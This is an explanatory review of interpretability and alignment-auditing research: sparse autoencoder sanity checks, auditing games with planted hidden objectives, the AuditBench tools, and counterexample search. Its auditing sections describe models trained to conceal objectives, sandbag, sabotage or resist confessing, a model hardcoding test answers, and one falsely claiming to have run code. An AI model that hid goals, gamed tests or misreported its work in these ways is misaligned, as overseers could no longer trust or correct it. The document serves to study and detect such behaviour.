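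### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of those models. One version kept only the learned embeddings, the numbers a model first uses to represent each token. Another randomised the embeddings as well, and a third was the model before any training.

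They also fed the trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared, to create a case in which the score ought to fail. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used each label to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage had activated that feature.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the random inputs were close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, so the score did sometimes reflect training. But it was least informative in the larger models, which are closer to the ones alignment researchers want to understand.

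The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a recognisable pattern, which the autoencoder can pick out. One feature from a random network responded to "papers" in the sense of both academic papers and abrasive papers. Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model described the second feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which shows how easily a labeller can mistake a shared spelling for an abstract concept.

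Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. Later layers of the trained models had features that responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features had accurate labels, while features in the random models responded to only one word or a few. They therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from a trained network, not that they learn nothing from one. They also point to an earlier study of chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be unusually easy to "explain" without any learning because so many of its concepts have their own word.

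### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In one version, they froze the decoder at random values, so every feature had a random direction. In another, they froze the encoder, which fixed in advance what would activate each feature. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to stay close to its random starting point. They trained all three versions on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with ordinary autoencoders.

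One of their tests measures how well researchers can use the features to edit facts. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language Parisians speak as French.

| Autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Score for editing facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
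| Decoder frozen at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard scores are not sufficient evidence that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion is sound, but the claim that random baselines "match" trained autoencoders rests mostly on the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Its encoder trains normally, and training can turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, so as much as 36 per cent of the direction's squared length can be learned. The two versions with a fully frozen part did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, and with a frozen encoder only about 30 per cent of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The scores can therefore detect a severely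 restricted autoencoder but not a moderately restricted one.

The frozen decoder matched full training, with both at 0.70, on one test in which a probe used a single feature to detect a concept. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They set each autoencoder to find exactly 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four designs reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An alignment researcher might care most about a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is about to deceive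 someone, and good reconstruction would not show that the autoencoder had found it.

Some benchmark scores have flaws that show up even without comparison to a random baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tracked six scores as autoencoders trained. Two got worse with more training at some settings, so they would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one. Most of the others could separate very different designs but not similar ones. Among four close variants, several scores ranked a different one first for each of three random seeds. The most reliable benchmark used probes on 113 datasets instead of the usual 5, which suggests that better measurement is possible.

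A readable feature also may not control much of a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders and measured how well strengthening their features steered a model. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.3, so the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. When they considered only the features best suited to steering, the correlation disappeared.

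A control can change what a result means without overturning it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a trained autoencoder to detect that fine-tuning had altered a model by more than the usual variation between training runs. A random set of directions detected the change just as clearly, so the result was real but gave no evidence that the autoencoder's features were meaningful. The paper tried only one random set, but if the finding holds up, researchers could run the test without training an autoencoder.

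### Explanations as statistical estimates

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 false alarms.

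The paper argues that AI interpretability has a similar problem and should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, with a margin of error and a test against chance. For a random-weights test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, and counts the number *k* of random networks that score at least as well. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

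With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The paper applied this test to probes, using 100 random networks for each task. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A review that contains "awful" is probably negative, and a random network preserves enough information about the words for a probe to pick this up. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks.

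A probe for geographic knowledge in a small Pythia model did pass the test. It could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were well ahead of the random layers. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much geographic knowledge the trained layers added.

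A deeper problem, which random networks can't solve, is that several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. In the paper's example, two components, *A* and *B*, both copy an input, and the output is on if either is on. If a researcher deletes everything except *A*, the network still works, so "*A* does it" looks like a complete explanation. But "*B* does it" passes the same test and is equally simple, so a preference for simplicity doesn't help.

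Another intervention, forcing a component on while the input is off, distinguishes the explanations. Forcing *A* on turns the output on, which "*B* does it" fails to predict. Forcing *B* on also turns the output on, which rules out "*A* does it" and leaves only the explanation that includes both components. Distinguishing the explanations is easy with two components, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that still fit instead of picking one.

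Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, so a researcher needs a *p*-value to cite an autoencoder's labels in a safety assessment, but not to use them for ideas about what to test next.

### Networks built to be readable

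If researchers built a language model with simple parts, they could compare a tool's output with a known answer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each multilayer perceptron can be active at once. This forces neurons to specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

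The model's neurons had an average interpretability score of 0.866. An ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and one with as many neurons but no limit on how many could be active scored 0.667, so sparsity mattered much more than size. Individual predictions also depended on few neurons. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98 per cent probability, and it kept 95 per cent of that probability with only 11 neurons left on. When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and words like "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

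They then used the model to test the tools. Each perceptron's output is exactly a sum of 8 known directions, so a good tool should recover those directions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder averaged 0.709 and a sparse autoencoder 0.465. This supports the use of transcoders in attribution graphs, but even the transcoder was often some way off in a very small model.

The directions are known by construction, but the claim that each neuron has a clear meaning still depends partly on the automated score, and random networks can also score well. The hunger experiment is better evidence because it tests what the neuron does.

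It isn't clear that developers could build large models this way. In these small models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 required a perceptron about 2.3 times as wide to maintain performance. A frontier company would also have to accept the design before training, so the approach can't help anyone inspect existing models.

### What could do the job of a kernel

No general method checks explanations the way a proof assistant's kernel checks proofs. Compact proofs come closest, but they work only for very small networks and for claims that people can formalise.

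Natural language autoencoders have an automatic check, because a second model has to rebuild the activation from the description. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether this check keeps the descriptions accurate. Training normally starts with Claude's guesses about what a network might be thinking as it reads a passage. The experimenters asked Claude for false statements instead, then trained the autoencoder as usual on activations from Qwen2.5-7B.

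At the end of training, another model that had read the passage judged 99.3 per cent of the autoencoder's claims implausible. The autoencoder still reconstructed 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for one that had started from honest guesses. Most of the information seems to come from the end of each description, which usually quotes the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that learned only from the final paragraphs of Claude's guesses reached 67 per cent.

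Honest guesses did not solve the problem, because only 7.6 per cent of the normal autoencoder's claims were plausible. For Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a passage's theme were judged plausible, but it reconstructed less of the variation (61 per cent). Ranking these autoencoders by reconstruction would therefore put the one with the highest share of plausible claims last.

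A better candidate is to test whether an explanation predicts how the model's output changes under intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a case in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph showed a feature for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed that way. Someone who distrusts the graph, or the AI system that drew it, can repeat the swap.

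*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated error, and if training has prepared the model for the conditions those interventions create. For example, if a researcher measures a word's importance by blanking it out, a model that has never seen a blank may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the word. The patching illusion is a similar problem, since the patch put the network into a state it never entered on its own.

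Which model researchers intervene on also matters. *DifFRACT* (2026) draws attribution graphs for FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and compares their predictions with what happens when it removes features from the original model. A test on the replacement model, which stands in for the original, could miss differences between the two.

A successful intervention still establishes less than a kernel's check of a proof. The proof covers every case in the theorem, while the swap from Texas to California tests only one prompt, and the model might handle another in a different way. Each graph also takes a great deal of human work to make.

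The wording of an explanation can also go beyond what the intervention tests. This resembles the specification gap in formal proofs. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a natural language autoencoder described a model as thinking that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and used the difference to alter the activation, and the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence of what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the choices could also change if the activation held a record of the instructions or just a leaning towards certain answers. The difference between these possibilities matters a good deal for a safety assessment.

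Interventions are also much better at showing that a feature affects a model's behavior than at showing that it doesn't. If strengthening a feature makes a model lie, the feature can cause lying. But if a researcher deletes a suspected "deception" feature and the behavior doesn't change, the feature may still matter, because networks often have backup pathways that take over.

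## Auditing experiments on models with planted behaviours

When auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the auditors missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking auditors who don't know what the behaviour is to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count the auditors' successes and compare the tools they used. These experiments test whether a tool helps people or AI agents find a behaviour that is really there, while tests on random networks check for false positives.

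An experiment of this kind is an auditing game, and the deliberately flawed model is a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology.

### Games with human auditors

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one of the best-known auditing games. Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective called reward-model sycophancy in a language model. Many developers train language models on scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings but makes systematic mistakes. A language model with the planted objective gives whatever answers the reward model would score highly, including ones that people dislike.

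Marks and colleagues taught the model this objective with documents that described it, then trained the model to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample background story for such documents, in which an Oxford study finds that reward models across the industry share odd preferences, and people joke online about AI-written recipes that needlessly include chocolate.

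Three of the four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes their success to inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. The result was encouraging, but it came from one model and four teams, and it did not show whether the teams would also have reported a planted objective in a harmless model.

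In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of human auditors had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. Three of the models were harmless, and the people who built the models were trying to fool the auditors. The auditors judged only one model correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they judged two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

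Auditors have done better against models that don't try to hide their planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

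Auditing games are hard to repeat with people, because auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. Researchers have therefore started to use AI agents as auditors instead. One such agent, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in February 2026 to compare auditing tools across many models. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

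The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which a model good at hiding something would not do. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised the original confessions, and it made models confess less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

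The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs for each model in each configuration, for 11,648 runs in total.

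### Which tools helped

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. Some of the extra tools were "black-box", meaning that they work only with a model's inputs and outputs. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model finishes it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. All three can expose what a model has learned to hide when it responds as the assistant.

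Prefilling, user sampling and text completion did not help when the agent had to think of its own inputs. Success rates were between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues then added what they call scaffolding, a second model that wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results. Success rose to 51.6 per cent for prefilling, 53.2 per cent for user sampling and 58.0 per cent for text completion, the three best results in the study.

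"White-box" tools use the model's internal activations. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push a model towards some kind of behaviour. To make one for honesty, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on an honest and a dishonest answer to the same prompt, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted:

*v* = *a*(honest) − *a*(dishonest)

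They then added 0.75*v* to the activations at every position in one layer while the model wrote its reply. The agent performed much worse with this steering, succeeding in only 22.3 per cent of runs. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed up these confessions. Another steering vector, based on replies that began like confessions, was more useful.

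The last step of a language model's computation turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words the model was predicting at that point. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent only the positions where the early prediction differed greatly from the final one. Neither the logit lens nor sparse autoencoders provided much benefit on any type of model.

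Activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, did better. Sheshadri and colleagues queried the oracle five times at every token of 50 standard prompts. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Whether white-box tools helped on average depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

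| How researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The gains appeared only on the type of model that was easiest to audit. The results of black-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. But on models trained on conversations and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A laboratory auditing its own model does not know which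 of these types the model resembles, so it can't assume that a tool's best result will carry over.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

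The agent used good tools too little or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill the model's responses, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also led the agent away from approaches that would have worked. Honesty steering did this by producing false confessions, and so did a set of ready-made transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read summaries of these transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and they missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have exposed.

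Finally, the agent could have the right evidence and still fail to think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for cheating.

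The gap can close when the agent uses a clue to design an experiment. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on the easiest version of the model. When it was also shown sparse autoencoder features about regulation and governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

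All these figures measure how much a tool helps Claude Haiku 4.5, and people might gain more or less from the same tool. A trained person would be less likely to forget that a tool was available, but would need far longer to read five descriptions of every token in 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may narrow the gap, so the ranking of tools could change even for AI auditors.

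The scoring is also generous, because a person given the agent's ten guesses would still have to work out which one was right. This would often be easy. For example, someone who suspected that a model flattered Anthropic's researchers could submit the same essay twice, once as an Anthropic employee and once as a competitor's employee, and compare the replies. The agent extends the person's understanding only if the person makes that comparison.

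*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) provides some direct evidence about people, though not with planted behaviours. In the study, 71 people tried to make AI models fail, with and without AI assistance that included suggested scenarios. With assistance, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. Of the 71 people, 30 improved, 6 did worse, and 35 never succeeded either way.

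### When the model can simply be asked

A white-box tool can look useful in an auditing game even if a few well-chosen questions to the model would have revealed the same thing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 small models to separate what such tools contribute from what questioning alone can reveal. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some had learned no explanation, and some confidently gave a false one based on facts the rule didn't use.

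An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with one other source of information, and had to predict the rest.

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
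| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they were truthful. When they weren't, the only tools that reliably helped were two feature-attribution methods, relevance patching and a simpler related method.

Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact was part of the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2 per cent or less for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so "colour" might score highly whether or not the model used colour to decide.

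However, relevance patching was no substitute for understanding the rule. When rules used four facts, every method was about 57 to 61 per cent accurate, while guessing would be right roughly half the time.

### Predicting what a change would do

In an auditing game, investigators try to find out what is wrong with a model. People who already know what a model did may instead want to know why. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, their system of prompt-editing experiments, to test such explanations on behaviours that nobody had planted. A good explanation should help someone predict how an edit to the prompt will affect the model's behaviour.

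An AI agent read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To exclude borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They scored the agent by how often it gave a higher probability to an edit with a large effect than to one with a small effect, so guessing would score 0.5.

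Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B with only the transcript. It scored 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. Changing the number of questions the agent could ask made no difference. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, using the natural language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

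The tools changed the agent's answers, but the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch tend to set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for another tool. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had answered correctly without the descriptions.

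Anthropic's researchers recommend natural language autoencoders mainly as a source of hypotheses, and a test of predictions may not measure that use fairly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also looked at four published cases in which the tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of badly translated training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without any tool output, and asked for five possible causes. Each model named the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool may still have saved the original researchers time, but these cases are weak evidence that it found something they couldn't have guessed.

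The test has limits. The agent could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Anyone with access to the model could also make the edit and see what happened, whereas interpretability tools matter most when no such check exists, for example when researchers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Still, if a tool fails on cases that can be checked, people have little reason to trust it on the others.

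Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the autoencoder use several layers and positions at once and reduced its false claims. The autoencoder got better at auditing tasks such as detecting when a hint had misled a model. Its performance on all of these tasks improved at first, but long training made it worse at some of them.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

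Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can make the behaviour unusually easy to find. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model replies but have nothing to do with the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools succeeded in auditing games but failed in their test. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name "xqc", so it doesn't look out of place.

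Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. Within each group, the models showed the quirk about equally often, but activation oracles identified it far more easily in some than in others. The average success rate was 41.1 per cent for the trained models, 16.3 per cent for new models that had learned the quirk only by imitating those models' outputs, and 10.8 per cent when the researchers had worked the quirk into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural behaviour might arise. The models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones might give different results.

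Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found them worse at ordinary conversation. Some could say little more than "yes" or "no". When the researchers retrained the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general ability. Damage to the models may therefore explain part of the logit lens's poor result in Pando.

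A planted behaviour may also be too faint for a fair test. If a model hardly shows the behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore filtered the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B, by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, and used seven of them. The main AuditBench results used the larger Llama models, which passed their creators' own checks.

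Kane and colleagues also tested their own method on behaviours that arose naturally. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already tends towards the behaviour should learn it more easily. They divide the resulting score by the score after unrestricted fine-tuning, so a ratio of 1 means the restriction made no difference.

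An earlier search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights free to change, the score was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours. An auditor can use the method without knowing which prompts trigger a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

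## Automated search for counterexamples

A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and anyone who doubts it can often check it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced one for the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces to 1884 and in its current form to 1939, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. Work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to this function:

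*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) explains the check. A tedious but simple calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But *F* sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can undo it. School arithmetic is enough to confirm this. For example, the last coordinate of *F*(1, −3/2, 13/2) is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

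Finding the function was the hard part. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security, suggests that the AI combined something like learned intuition with a very large search. Checking the function was quick. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report that they checked it independently in Isabelle on the day it was announced.

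When a search finds no counterexample, the claim could still be false outside the range searched. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that computer calculations had confirmed the two-dimensional conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100 but did not settle degree 101.

### How much an empty search is worth

Statistics can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate even if it passed every test. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

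After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is therefore 1 failure in 1,000. A model at that limit would fail about 1,000 times a day if it received a million daily requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, its developers would need about 3 million clean tests.

The rule holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Developers who test a model on 3,000 ordinary homework requests learn little about how it behaves when it controls a company's servers or when someone is trying to make it fail.

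The overlap between two searches for faults gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. Category Labs, a company that works on the Monad blockchain, describes the method in a 2026 report. If the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, of which *m* are the same, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Suppose one AI model finds 20 bugs in a program and another finds 15, including 5 of the same ones. The estimated total is 60 bugs, and the models have found 30, so about 30 remain. However, the method assumes that the searches are independent. Two models with similar training may find the same easy bugs and overlook the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low.

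### Fuzzing a program with a correctness proof

A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of strange inputs to find ones that make it crash. It typically starts with some valid files, makes random changes to them and runs the program on the results. If a changed file makes the program execute code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Programmers can also add checks that stop the program whenever it uses memory it shouldn't, since many such faults would otherwise go unnoticed.

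Property-based testing can find wrong answers as well as crashes. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, for example that sorting a list keeps all its items, and the testing software generates inputs that might break it. When an input breaks the rule, the software usually looks for a simpler one that also breaks it, so the programmer might get a list of two numbers instead of 200.

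*Maestro* (Li, Shui et al., 2026) uses a similar test in a system that writes programs along with proofs in Lean. One AI agent writes the code, and another looks for permitted inputs that make it fail and compares each output with the formal specification. If later proof attempts turn up a counterexample that both agents missed, the system sends the code back for repair.

Fuzzing can also test software that already has a proof. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests would not learn that the code was supposed to be correct and give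 up. The agent, a version of Claude, then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code. They did find two faults outside it:

- **The Lean runtime**, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, reserved too little memory for very large arrays. To store *n* bytes it reserved *n* + 24, but the computer's counter went back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and try to read far more into them.
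- **The archive parser**, the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files, trusted the size stated in the file. A tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved any theorems about the parser.

The proof covered every input of the permitted size, but only for compression and decompression. The fuzzers tried a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, but they ran the whole program, including the parts that the proof had left out or assumed to be correct. The rule of three does not apply to the 105.8 million runs, because a fuzzer bases new inputs on old ones and its files look nothing like the ones people usually compress. The runs were also mainly a search for crashes and memory faults, so they might not have exposed a wrong answer.

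### Refuting a claim before trying to prove it

A counterexample can save researchers from trying to prove something false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example from July 2026 in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Buzzard had asked two AI models to write an exposition of a mathematical theory and noticed nothing wrong when reading it. Then a company called Logos ran the text through a tool that translates mathematics into Lean, and the tool produced an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. Buzzard found this much more useful than a complaint that the argument was hard to follow, and corrected the text.

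In the same month, OpenAI's model Sol found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck. It was much harder to check by hand than Alpöge's function, and came with 12 pages of explanation that Buzzard declined to read. Four hours later, Claude Fable had turned the proof into 1,076 lines of Lean. Buzzard took less than five minutes to check that the theorem used only standard definitions, that it was stated correctly, and that Lean accepted the proof.

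AI systems do not always look for counterexamples when they should. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that three false statements in a Lean library survived several rounds of AI review. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve rises above the rectangle. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and suggesting bigger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples.

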